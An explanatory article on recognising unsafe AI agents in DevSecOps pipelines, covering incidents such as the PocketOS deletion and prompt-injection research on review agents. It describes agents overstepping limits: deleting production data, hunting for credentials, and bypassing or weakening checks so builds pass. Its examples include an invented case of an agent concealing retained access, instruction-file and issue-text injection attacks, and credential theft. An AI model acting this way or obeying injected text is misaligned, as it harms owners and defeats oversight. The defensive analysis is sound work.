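# Warning signs that an AI agent is unsafe in a DevSecOps pipeline, and how to revise security assumptions about automation

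## What an agent does in a pipeline, and what makes it unsafe

DevSecOps is a way of building and running software in which developers, security staff and operations staff share one continuous process. It extends DevOps, an earlier practice that brought developers and operations staff together so that changes reach users quickly and in small steps. *DevSecOps Practices* (2026), a draft guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes DevSecOps as DevOps with security embedded in every phase of the software's life. Teams used to check security last, when the product was nearly finished, but in DevSecOps much of the checking happens automatically every time somebody changes the code.

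That work happens in the pipeline, the automated path from a code change through build, tests and security checks to deployment. Engineers usually call it CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery. A pipeline consists of jobs, and each job runs on a runner, which is a machine or a container (a walled-off environment inside a machine). For most of the history of pipelines, a job was a fixed script, but teams now use agents there as well. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools such as a shell, a code repository or a cloud API. NIST's *Introduction* to the same guide describes the change as a step from giving recommendations to executing multi-step tasks, and in June GitHub (2026), the code-hosting company, opened a public preview of a product that runs agents inside its customers' pipelines. Most of the security trouble arises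 because an agent picks each command after reading the result of the last one, whereas a script's commands are set before the job starts.

### One change, from commit to deployment

Suppose a billing service prints the wrong due date on invoices for customers in New Zealand. A customer complains, and someone opens an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of problems. NIST divides the life of software into seven phases (plan, develop, build, test, release, deploy, operate) and adds control gates, which are technical or organisational conditions that a change has to meet before it moves on. The issue belongs to the planning phase, where a triage agent can read it, label it, look for duplicates and suggest who should handle it. If the project is public, anyone can write the text the agent reads.

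Next a developer writes the fix, or asks an agent on the developer's own machine to write it. The fix might need three lines in one file, but the agent may have access to far more. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a security non-profit, notes that many developers switch on auto-accept, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and that the agent then works with the developer's full permissions.

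The developer commits the fix, which records it in the project's history, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge it into the main code. Colleagues review the proposal, and a review agent may also read it and comment or suggest edits. This agent runs on a runner, so it can use whatever the pipeline gives it access to. On GitHub, that includes a job token, a temporary credential that is created for each job, works only in a single repository and expires when the job ends. A token can last up to six hours on GitHub's own runners and up to 24 on runners that a company hosts itself. The author of the job can restrict the token's permissions further, for instance to reading code and writing comments. By default, a pull request from an outsider's copy of the project gets read-only access.

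The pipeline then builds the software. It compiles the code, fetches the outside packages the code depends on, and packs the result into an artifact, a unit ready to install. Next, it runs tests and scanners that look for known vulnerabilities and for passwords left in the code. When one of these steps fails, a repair agent can take over. It reads the error log, edits the code, pushes a new commit and tries again. The files it can edit may include the tests and the pipeline's own configuration, so it could change the checks that its code has to pass.

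Finally, the pipeline releases the artifact to an approved store and installs it in production, the live systems that customers use. A deployment agent can run the installation, watch for errors and roll the change back. NIST wants automated controls to support a person's authorisation of the release, not replace it. It has been more cautious in its own demonstrations than vendors have been in their products. So far it has used AI for planning, development and analysing feedback, under direct human supervision, and has left autonomous agents to a later phase of the project.

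At each of these points, more access is often available than the task requires. The table's rows on the developer's machine and on review follow OWASP's description; the other rows are inferences from the tasks.

| Where the agent acts | What the task requires | What is often within reach as well |
|---|---|---|
| Triaging issues | Reading the issue, writing labels and comments | Any secret on the runner |
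| Writing code on a developer's machine | One project folder, one branch | SSH keys (for logging in to servers), cloud access tokens, other repositories |
| Reviewing a change | Reading the change, writing comments | Secrets that the whole organisation shares, deployment credentials, write access to the repository |
| Repairing a build | Reading logs, pushing to one branch | Test files, pipeline configuration, build secrets |
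| Deploying | Installing one approved artifact | Wider control of production, databases |

The right-hand column is so full partly because of how runners work. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the security design of its agent product, explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub job shares one trust domain. Tokens and keys sit in configuration files and environment variables (named values that programs read from their surroundings), where every process on the machine can read them. GitHub considers this an advantage for scripts that do the same thing each time, because the parts fit together easily and run fast. But an agent with a shell can also search those files, the SSH keys, the job's logs and the Linux directory that exposes details of running processes. So even if the job token has narrow permissions, the machine may hold much stronger credentials.

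### When an agent is unsafe

An agent is unsafe when its likely actions, given its access, exceed what its owner authorised.

The definition includes the word "likely" because an agent with a shell could in principle do almost anything, and counting every possibility would make all such agents unsafe. The word also allows an agent to be called unsafe before it does any damage. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* warns that an agent can complete an unintended action before a human can intervene. What an agent is likely to do depends on the model, the task and the text it reads while working.

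"Authorised" is narrower than "permitted". In the invoice example, the agent may have permission to push code to forty repositories from the laptop, but the developer authorised it only to correct a date.

The same model can therefore be safe in one place and unsafe in another. GitHub's product can run Copilot, Codex or Claude Code, coding agents that developers also use on their own machines. By default, it gives the agent no secrets, read-only tools and access to a short list of network addresses. The agent can only propose changes to the repository. After it exits, a separate job with its own limited permissions filters the proposals, removes anything that looks like a secret and applies the kinds of change that the workflow's author declared in advance, such as a maximum of three pull requests. Suppose a developer runs one of those agents on a laptop, with auto-accept on and a production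 database password in the environment, and the agent issues the same bad command in both places, one that sends every environment variable to an outside address. GitHub's runner would have no password to send, and its firewall would block the address. On the laptop, the command would send out the password. A good safety score for a model therefore cannot by itself show whether an agent built on it is safe.

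GitHub's arrangement also has limits. A coding agent needs compilers, scripts and the state of the repository, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the host machine's files and hides selected locations. Any sensitive file outside those locations remains readable. GitHub also cautions that custom steps and integrations need separate review, and that an agent with no access to secrets could still flood a project's maintainers with pointless issues. A deployment that is safe in one configuration can become unsafe when the configuration changes.

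A weakness of this definition is that owners rarely write down what they authorise. A person told to "tidy up the test servers" knows roughly where to stop, or asks. AWS observes that agents might not understand such unstated limits, or pause when something looks unusual. Somebody often has to work out afterwards, from a one-line request, what the owner authorised, and two reasonable people may disagree.

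### Four causes of a dangerous action

Anthropic sorts dangerous actions by four causes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that allows or blocks an agent's actions. The examples below are invented.

The most common worry in everyday use is overreach, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The agent pursues the task it received but takes steps that the user would not approve. For example, a developer asks an agent to fix the invoice build. A vulnerability scan is blocking the build, so the agent edits the pipeline configuration to make the scan optional. The build passes, and the agent reports success.

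An honest mistake looks similar from outside, but it happens because the agent has a fact wrong, usually about how far the damage could spread. For example, an agent asked to empty the test database before a trial run might find a database with "staging" in its name and delete the contents, even though the finance team is using it for month-end figures.

In a prompt injection, an outsider puts instructions in text that the agent reads for its work, and the agent obeys them. For example, a stranger files an issue about rounding errors that includes a hidden request for the runner's environment variables "to help reproduce the problem". The triage agent then posts the variables in a public comment.

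In the remaining case, the model pursues a goal of its own. Suppose a team plans to retire an agent and asks it to prepare the new list of accounts with access to production. The agent keeps its own account on the list and leaves that entry out of its summary. Nobody asked it to do this, no outsider suggested it, and doing so does not help with the task.

These causes are harder to tell apart in real incidents than in theory. Anthropic describes three incidents from its internal log of agent misbehaviour: one agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third attempted to alter the structure of a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, though the deleted branches could equally have been an honest mistake. One way to distinguish the two is to ask what would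 have prevented the action. If a correct fact would have prevented it, such as "finance uses that database", the agent made a mistake. The agent overreached if it had its facts right and lacked only permission. If the cause was prompt injection, removing the outsider's text should prevent the action.

A goal of the model's own is the hardest cause to establish, because an investigator can infer it only when none of those remedies would have helped. A model that concealed its aims well would also leave much the same log as one that merely overreached. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see models acting on goals of their own in practice, although it evaluates every model for this before release. That is a developer's judgement of its own products, made when the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it does not cover later models.

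If the aim is only to prevent harm, the cause of an unsafe action may not matter much. Anthropic's position is that the defence is to block the action, whatever the cause. The cause matters more afterwards, because clearer instructions might fix overreach but would do little about a stranger who can still write to the issue list.

### Standing conditions and behaviour

A warning sign is an observable event or condition that is more likely when an agent is unsafe than when it is working as intended. Some warning signs are standing conditions, which are facts about the deployment that hold before the agent has done anything, such as a long-lived token in a file the agent can read. Others are behaviours, such as searching the disk for tokens. A team can find standing conditions by reviewing its configuration before the agent's first run, but it can detect behaviours only if someone keeps a record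 of what the agent does.

In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported a case that involved both a standing condition and a behaviour, in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*. An AI coding assistant doing a routine code review could not find its configuration file. It instead collected all of the machine's environment variables and leaked live passwords. The standing condition was that the passwords were already in the environment, and the behaviour was collecting every variable. Udinmwen's account includes the assistant's own admission of the leak, which deserves some caution because a language model's explanation of its conduct is weaker evidence than a log of its commands.

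Standing conditions are common. When a developer using Claude Code approves a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. The security company Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories for these files. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* reports that Apiiro found 104,185 copies across 103,617 repositories, with 2,539 sensitive secrets in 1,994 of those repositories (about 2%). Most of the repositories belonged to individual developers, so the figure is weak evidence about the private pipelines of large companies. It also doesn't show that any agent misused a secret. A standing condition helps a team judge how much damage is possible (the blast radius), but gives almost no evidence of whether anything has gone wrong.

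Behaviour is better evidence about the agent itself, but any single instance can be innocent. For example, listing the environment variables is an ordinary step in fixing a broken build. In a hypothetical company, 50 of 10,000 agent sessions are unsafe, and agents list all the variables in half of the unsafe sessions and 5% of the others. Although the sign is ten times as common in unsafe sessions, it appears in 25 of them and in about 498 harmless ones, so a session that shows it has roughly a 5% chance of being unsafe. That is enough reason to review the session, but not to assume an attack.

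The two kinds of sign also need to be considered together. An agent that searches for tokens in a container that has none does no harm there, but it shows what it might do on a machine that has some. GitHub seems to follow similar reasoning, since it keeps secrets away from its agents but still records sensitive actions inside the agent's container, such as reads of environment variables.

### Eight assumptions of older automation

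The security rules around most pipelines predate agents, and they rest on beliefs about scripts. AWS draws the contrast plainly: traditional software executes deterministic instructions, so that a person who has read the script knows, more or less, what the job will do. The beliefs were never strictly true. Chandramouli, Kautz and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Strategies for the Integration of Software Supply Chain Security*, recall the Solorigate attack, in which intruders compromised a single point in a supplier's chain and reached several government agencies. They blame the success of such attacks on the implicit trust that people place in legitimate channels such as software updates. Still, with scripts the beliefs held often enough for teams to build on them, usually without writing them down. There are eight:

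1. A job does only what its author wrote.
2. Data are not instructions.
3. Reviewers understand the changes in front of them and keep pace with them.
4. An unused credential is harmless.
5. A passed check means a compliant change.
6. An approval means that someone looked.
7. The same input gives the same behaviour.
8. Stopping the job stops the harm.

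## Signs that an agent is acting beyond its task

An owner's authorisation is narrower than the agent's permissions, but it can be wider than the task, which is the request as worded. In the invoice example, the request was to correct a due date. The developer would also accept a new test for New Zealand dates, which the request didn't mention, but not a change to the tax calculation, even if that code is in the same folder and the agent has permission to edit it.

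An agent overreaches when it does something its permissions allow but it wasn't authorised to do. A program can list the permissions and store the request, but a reviewer has to infer what was authorised from the request and from how the team normally works.

Whether an agent has exceeded its task can depend on how the user's silence is interpreted. Anthropic's classifier treats everything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order. Anthropic makes a few exceptions to keep the agent useful, such as installing packages that the project already lists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, reports that when models misbehave in coding work, it is generally because they are too eager to finish and make the opposite assumption, that an action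 is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. If a user says nothing about deleting files from a shared server, Anthropic's rule forbids deleting them, but a model that makes the assumption OpenAI describes may delete them anyway.

### Six signs in an agent's log

Anthropic has published five examples adapted from its log of agent misbehaviour, each showing a different sign. OpenAI's card describes similar cases from a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra took over coding tasks that OpenAI's staff had previously given to other models.

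In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and searched environment variables and configuration files for other API tokens without asking permission. Anthropic blocks such searches because a token found this way might belong to a different task. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a bot token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages under the service's identity. Nothing in the conversation gave Astra permission to take the token, though reading the messages may have been a sensible way to find the bug.

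Some agents overreach by guessing what a short request leaves out, such as which item the user means or how far the request extends. One user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The job could have belonged to a colleague. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select the old ones and issued a delete command, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

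An agent is usually easier to judge when it has just failed a check. In Anthropic's example, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with a flag that skips verification. OpenAI's example is less clear-cut. A user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them directly from an unreviewed branch, but a safeguard allowed deployments only from the main branch. Astra added an exception to the deployment script and then tried to deploy. The user had asked for the deployment, but not for a change to a safeguard that other people rely on.

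In Anthropic's last example, an agent wrote a command to share a script for debugging by posting it on Gist, GitHub's service for sharing snippets of text. Anthropic treats this as a leak because the user might consider the script confidential.

The sixth sign is that an agent takes a broader role than its task needs. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked for an hourly helper that would watch for failing checks, fix tests, open pull requests and merge them under set conditions. The helper needed a fair amount of access, but Astra enabled every available action across its chat, source-control and task-tracking connections, turned off approval for individual actions, and put the helper on a schedule.

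Each of these actions can also be innocent. The log entries and explanations below are illustrations.

| Sign | Log entry that shows it | Innocent explanation | Fact that separates the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for other credentials after an access error | "Access denied", then a search for the word "token" across the whole home directory | The agent is looking for the credential that the project's setup guide names | Whether the agent used a credential issued for this task or one issued for something else |
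| Guessing the target of a deletion | A query that lists items, then a delete command with an identifier that the user never gave | The agent created that item itself earlier in the session | Whether the identifier appears in the request or among the things the session created |
| Widening a vague request | A delete command with a wildcard, aimed at a shared server | The team has a written rule for what counts as old, and it includes the server | Whether an instruction or rule covers every item on the list |
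| Retrying with a safety check switched off | The same command twice, the second time with a flag such as `--no-verify` | The check is broken, and a maintainer has told everyone to skip it | Whether a person with authority over the check gave that instruction before the retry |
| Publishing internal material to an outside service | An upload to an address outside the company | The project is open source and the text is already public | Whether the same text was public before, or the user named the service |
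| Asking for a broader role than the task needs | A request for administrator rights or "all actions" | The platform offers nothing narrower | Whether a narrower role existed that would have been enough |

The facts in the last column are usually in the original request, the setup guide, or a message from a maintainer, and seldom in the list of commands. A team that keeps only the commands will see many signs but will rarely be able to tell whether the agent went beyond its task, so it should keep the request and any later instructions with the commands.

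These signs should be far less common in everyday work than in tests built around barriers. When OpenAI placed models in front of barriers such as "access denied" errors, mostly in low-stakes situations, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The simulation of staff tasks is a better guide to everyday rates. Out of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags (0.063%) for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, and Sol received 73 (0.135%). At Astra's rate, a company that gives its agents 1,000 tasks a day would see about three such cases in a working week.

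These figures come from the company that sells the model, and they count only what an automated monitor flagged. In 9.6% of the tasks, Astra's reasoning also showed awareness that it might be in a test. Although Astra, the newer model, was safer overall, it received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

Counts of reported incidents don't help much in estimating how often agents act beyond their task, because nobody knows how many uneventful sessions took place over the same period. For example, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took covert, deceptive or unrequested actions, as cited in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026).

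### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The events ran as follows:

1. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system where developers try out changes.
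2. It ran into a credential mismatch. Errors of this kind are common, and this one was not a warning sign.
3. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
4. It went looking for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. This was the first moment at which a sign was visible in the agent's actions.
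5. It sent Railway a single request to delete the volume, using that token.
6. Railway's system carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database, and the backups that PocketOS relied on went with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

Only someone reading the agent's reasoning as it worked could have seen the choice in the third step earlier. The search in the fourth step was ordinary file access, which a monitor can record. But a person would have had little chance of stopping the deletion once the agent sent the request, so the search would have been a useful warning only if something had automatically paused the session when it began.

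By the test in the table, the search was a sign that the agent was acting beyond its task. Crane had created the token so that PocketOS could add and remove web domains, but the agent used it to delete storage.

The case combines overreach with an honest mistake. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the volume was shared. Like the assistant's admission in the password leak, this explanation is weak evidence, and Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that agents can tell users what they want to hear. But the explanation fits the sequence of events. If it is right, correct information about the volume might have saved the production data. The deletion would still have been unauthorised, because nobody had asked the agent to delete a staging volume either.

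Crane also argues that the agent broke explicit safety rules. The rule it quoted prohibits destructive *git* commands (git is the program that records changes to code) unless the user requests them. The agent had instead sent a request to a hosting company, which is not a git command. Any developer would see that a ban on overwriting a branch without permission also covers deleting a database. But a model that assumes everything is allowed unless prohibited will go wrong when a rule's wording covers less than its author intended.

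Crane and Railway disagree about why the token was so powerful. Crane writes that Railway's tokens aren't limited by operation or environment, and that nothing warned him of this when he created his. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment. He concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious, and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. He also acknowledges that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, while the older interface that the agent called deleted immediately. Railway has since added the delay there too.

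PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, so reservations and customers added since then were missing. The next morning, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Railway, which kept separate disaster backups at another site, recovered the data itself, so the three-month-old backup was only a stopgap. Some accounts rely on Crane's first post and so give the impression that the loss was permanent. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) shows that Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again with all its data.

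The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026, and 27 April is the date of the recovery. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) dates Crane's post to 25 April, a Saturday, and in the post he says the deletion happened the previous afternoon, a Friday. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also gives 24 April. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated summary, mentions a 30-hour outage, but thirty hours was roughly how long Crane had been waiting for an answer about recovery when he wrote his post.

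An agent can also make this kind of deletion with access it already has, without searching for credentials. Chandler describes a case from March in which Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, was building a new website on the same infrastructure as the club's course platform. He let Claude Code run Terraform, a tool that creates and destroys cloud resources according to a configuration file. The agent created duplicate resources by mistake, tried to remove them, and deleted the platform's production database. AWS restored the data within 24 hours. Grigorev blamed himself for letting the agent run the command to destroy resources. Because the agent already had the access it needed, a monitor that watched only for credential searches would not have raised an alarm. The warning sign was that the agent was deleting resources it had not created in that session.

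### A disputed case: the Kiro outage

In December 2025 a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, went down, and people still disagree about whether an agent was to blame. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* summarises a February *Financial Times* report, based on four unnamed sources, that the outage lasted 13 hours and involved Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* repeats the report's central allegation that Kiro chose on its own to delete and re-create the environment.

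Amazon rejects this interpretation and attributes the event to human error. It says somebody had misconfigured a role, the set of permissions under which the work ran, and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. Amazon describes the event as extremely limited, affecting one service (a tool customers use to examine their AWS spending) in one of its 39 regions, and says no customer contacted it about the event. It also calls the newspaper's claim of a second incident entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro by default requests authorisation before it takes any action.

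These accounts contradict each other less than the dispute suggests, because Amazon is describing what the agent was allowed to do and the newspaper's sources are describing what it chose to do. An agent can have too broad a role and also use that role to do something drastic. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the same environment, but that doesn't mean a person would have. A tendency to tear down and rebuild when a small repair would do is a property of the agent, however broad its role is.

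The available accounts don't establish whether the engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro showed the engineer the proposed deletion and the engineer approved it, the agent stayed within its authorisation and the mistake was human. If the engineer had turned off the approval prompt or approved something vaguer, the agent clearly widened the request. A log of the request, the proposed action and the reply would quickly settle this, but AWS kept its internal report private. There are also reasons to be cautious about both accounts, since Amazon sells Kiro and the newspaper's sources are anonymous.

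The outage is therefore good evidence of excessive permissions, which Amazon concedes, but weak evidence that the agent acted beyond its task. Amazon now requires a second person to review access to production, a remedy that fits either explanation.

### Out-of-scope attacks in a government simulation

On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published a test of whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside simulated cybersecurity exercises, particularly through supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none. Nobody had requested these attacks. The tests touched no live systems, and OpenAI's cyber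 classifiers, which normally block this kind of activity, were off.

In the results from both OpenAI's card and AISI's post, a clearer statement of scope made the attacks rare but did not eliminate them. The card came out more than three weeks before the post and contains earlier figures from the same line of testing. Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. AISI was still running follow-up experiments when the card came out, so the 12% and the 29.2% are separate measurements.

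One warning sign is an agent that asks for permission and then acts without a human reply. Astra often asked before attacking, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. According to OpenAI's card, Astra tried to ask in 81% of cases and went ahead with only automated messages to rely on in 27%. This result is the most directly relevant to pipelines, because an agent repairing a build overnight may also have nobody to answer it.

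The 29.2% figure is useless for estimating how often an agent would do something similar while fixing an invoice date, because the exercises were difficult hacking tasks and the models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's customers normally have. Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, which AISI regards as the main limitation. The figure would be less worrying if Astra attacked only targets it correctly believed were fake.

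An earlier incident weakens that reassurance, though it mostly involved a different model. In July, AISI discovered that agents in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own cyber evaluations had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its cyber classifiers. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's conclusion that capable agents with internal or privileged access can cause harm by acting beyond their authorised scope, as can people who misuse public models. Many pipeline agents have such access.

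The simulation also shows that one safety test can be a poor guide to the results of another. In OpenAI's own test, models faced extremely hard hacking problems and could cheat by attacking a planted target nearby. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none, but in AISI's simulation Astra was the worse of the two by a wide margin. OpenAI warns that its test covered only two planted services and provides limited evidence about other tasks. A team that chose between these models based on either result could easily choose wrongly for its own pipeline, and would learn more from trying both on its own tasks.

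In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that two later models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every run they completed. AISI had told them to do so, and the network had no security staff to respond, so the result doesn't measure how often either model exceeds its task. But it does make exceeding a task more dangerous, because weak internal defences are less likely to stop these models.

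### Does a job do only what its author wrote?

This assumption is nearly true of a script, since even a disastrous script does what its text specifies. But the author of an agent's job writes only a request. PocketOS's routine staging task didn't mention deleting a volume, so even a word-by-word review beforehand would have found nothing wrong with it.

The assumption arguably still holds nearly all the time. In OpenAI's simulation, more than 99.9% of Astra's tasks passed without a serious flag, and human engineers with broad access also do things that nobody requested. That is a fair argument for using agents, but security rules exist for the remaining cases, and a single such case was enough to cause the incident at PocketOS.

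Instructions do affect how likely an agent is to overreach. A clearer scope made out-of-scope attacks much rarer in AISI's tests. In separate tests that OpenAI ran in simulated office software, a written policy on when to ask for confirmation cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% but barely changed Astra's (3.4% to 3.0%). Neither measure brought the rate to zero. Instructions are easy to add, so a team should write them carefully, but it can't rely on them to limit what the job might do.

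If a separate job applies the agent's proposals, as in GitHub's product, a team can still assume that this job does roughly what its author wrote. It is safer to assume that the agent itself may do anything allowed by the credentials it can get, including ones it was never meant to find.

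## Signs that outside text is steering the agent

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was trying to finish the task its user had given it, whereas an agent that follows a prompt injection is carrying out an outsider's instructions.

This can happen because a language model receives the vendor's standing rules, the workflow author's request and an issue filed by a stranger as one stretch of text. Markers show where each part begins, and training makes the model give some parts more weight than others, but this learned habit sometimes fails. The failure is dangerous because the workflow gives the agent credentials. A stranger can't read a project's secrets or push to its code, but the agent often can, so the stranger only needs to get the agent to read and follow an instruction. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its authority on behalf of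 someone who has none, and OWASP applies it to review agents that handle pull requests with access to an organisation's secrets.

Attackers already try to steer agents with outside text, and in June Microsoft (2026) described attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors. One attacker hid instructions in an HTML comment in an issue. A browser doesn't display the comment, but a model reads it with the rest of the issue. Another attacker filed what looked like a feature request for diagnostic telemetry, and the triage agent followed its steps and added an invisible, malicious image tag to a documentation page. If someone had merged that change, the page would have sent visitors' session tokens (which keep them logged in) to the attacker. The repository was a copy of a large open-source project, and Microsoft believes the attacker was rehearsing.

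In April the security engineer Aonan Guan and two researchers at Johns Hopkins University published "Comment and Control", an attack that worked against review and coding agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. In each case the agent read an outsider's title, comment or issue, ran commands, and sent credentials back through GitHub. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, two of the three agents started automatically, while somebody had to assign the issue to Copilot by hand. The fixes were narrow, with Google adding warnings to the agent's standing rules and Anthropic blocking a single tool. Guan told SecurityWeek that Anthropic's agent was still vulnerable in principle, although he hadn't tried to break the fix completely.

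### Two routes, and why agents trust one of them more

A workflow can pass outside text to an agent along with its task, in the title, description or comments of an issue or pull request. Outside text can also come in an instruction file, a repository file such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that an agent loads as guidance from its operator.

Agents give instruction files more weight because owners use them to explain how to work on the project, such as how to run the tests or which coding conventions to use. The files would be pointless if agents didn't follow them. Vendors therefore load them before the agent sees any of the contribution. Anthropic's pipeline product, Claude Code Action, directs the model to always read and follow CLAUDE.md.

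The weakness appears when the pipeline copies a pull request's version of the project onto the runner for review, including any instruction file the contributor has added or changed. A stranger can therefore write the rules an agent follows when reviewing their unaccepted work.

GitHub gives jobs from outsiders' pull requests read-only access by default and withholds secrets from them, but neither limit does much about this. Both guard against an outsider's code, but an instruction file can steer an agent without running any code, and an agent with read-only access can still write a misleading review.

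Vendors disagree about which version of these files an agent should load. In July GitHub (2026) switched its Copilot review agent from the files in the base branch, the code a project has already accepted, to those in the head branch, which holds the proposed change. It also added CLAUDE.md, GEMINI.md and REVIEW.md to the files the agent reads. GitHub made the switch so that teams could test new instructions before merging them, and its documentation mentions no exception for outsiders. Anthropic instead loads some settings from the base branch. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how a malicious tool-settings file in a pull request could make Claude Code Action run an attacker's code. Since version 1.0.74, the action restores that file and Claude's settings folder from the base branch before it starts.

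GitHub's choice suits a closed team, where only colleagues can open pull requests, but a project that accepts contributions from strangers is safer using the base branch.

### What happened on live pipelines

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes on real GitHub workflows. The researchers' program creates a temporary repository, installs a vendor's published workflow, opens a pull request or issue that contains the attack, and lets GitHub run the agent. It then checks what happened in the repository, such as whether a token appeared in a comment, and deletes everything. A model judged whether reviews had missed a flaw, and the researchers checked each verdict themselves.

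The researchers tried eleven named attacks on five workflows built on products from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, a maker of coding agents. No maintainer approved the runs beforehand. The researchers used the vendors' GitHub configurations unchanged, except for Google's, where they changed the trigger so that the workflow could run on outsiders' pull requests with access to the repository's secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning. They ran each attack five times against each model they paired it with. Each provider's product was vulnerable to at least one serious attack.

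The table counts the attacks that succeeded against each model. It leaves out one attack that only runs up costs and two tests of the Cline workflow. The OpenAI models faced fewer attacks through ordinary text because their workflow doesn't handle issues.

| Model | Through issue or pull request text | Through an instruction file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
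| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Six of the nine models refused every instruction in ordinary text, but seven followed both instruction files. The researchers also delivered identical instructions by both routes, so the wording of the attacks doesn't explain the difference. In ten of the fourteen such comparisons among those seven models, the instruction file worked where the pull request text had failed.

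One of the two instruction-file attacks steals credentials. On Google's workflow, the target was the key to which model usage is billed. Google's program removes this key from the environment of any command the agent runs, but the key stays in the parent program's memory. All three Gemini models failed to recover it in every run when the request to do so was in the pull request's description, but the attack worked in every run when the same request was in GEMINI.md.

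The other attack targets the agent's judgement. The pull request adds code meant to protect a website against forged requests, but the code takes slightly longer to reject a guessed token when more of the guess is correct, so an attacker can work out the secret token by timing the replies. The pull request also adds an instruction file with a plausible rule that a separate security team reviews such comparisons and the agent should leave them alone. Claude flagged the flaw when the file was absent, but with the file present it reported that the token comparison was fine and criticised only matters unrelated to security.

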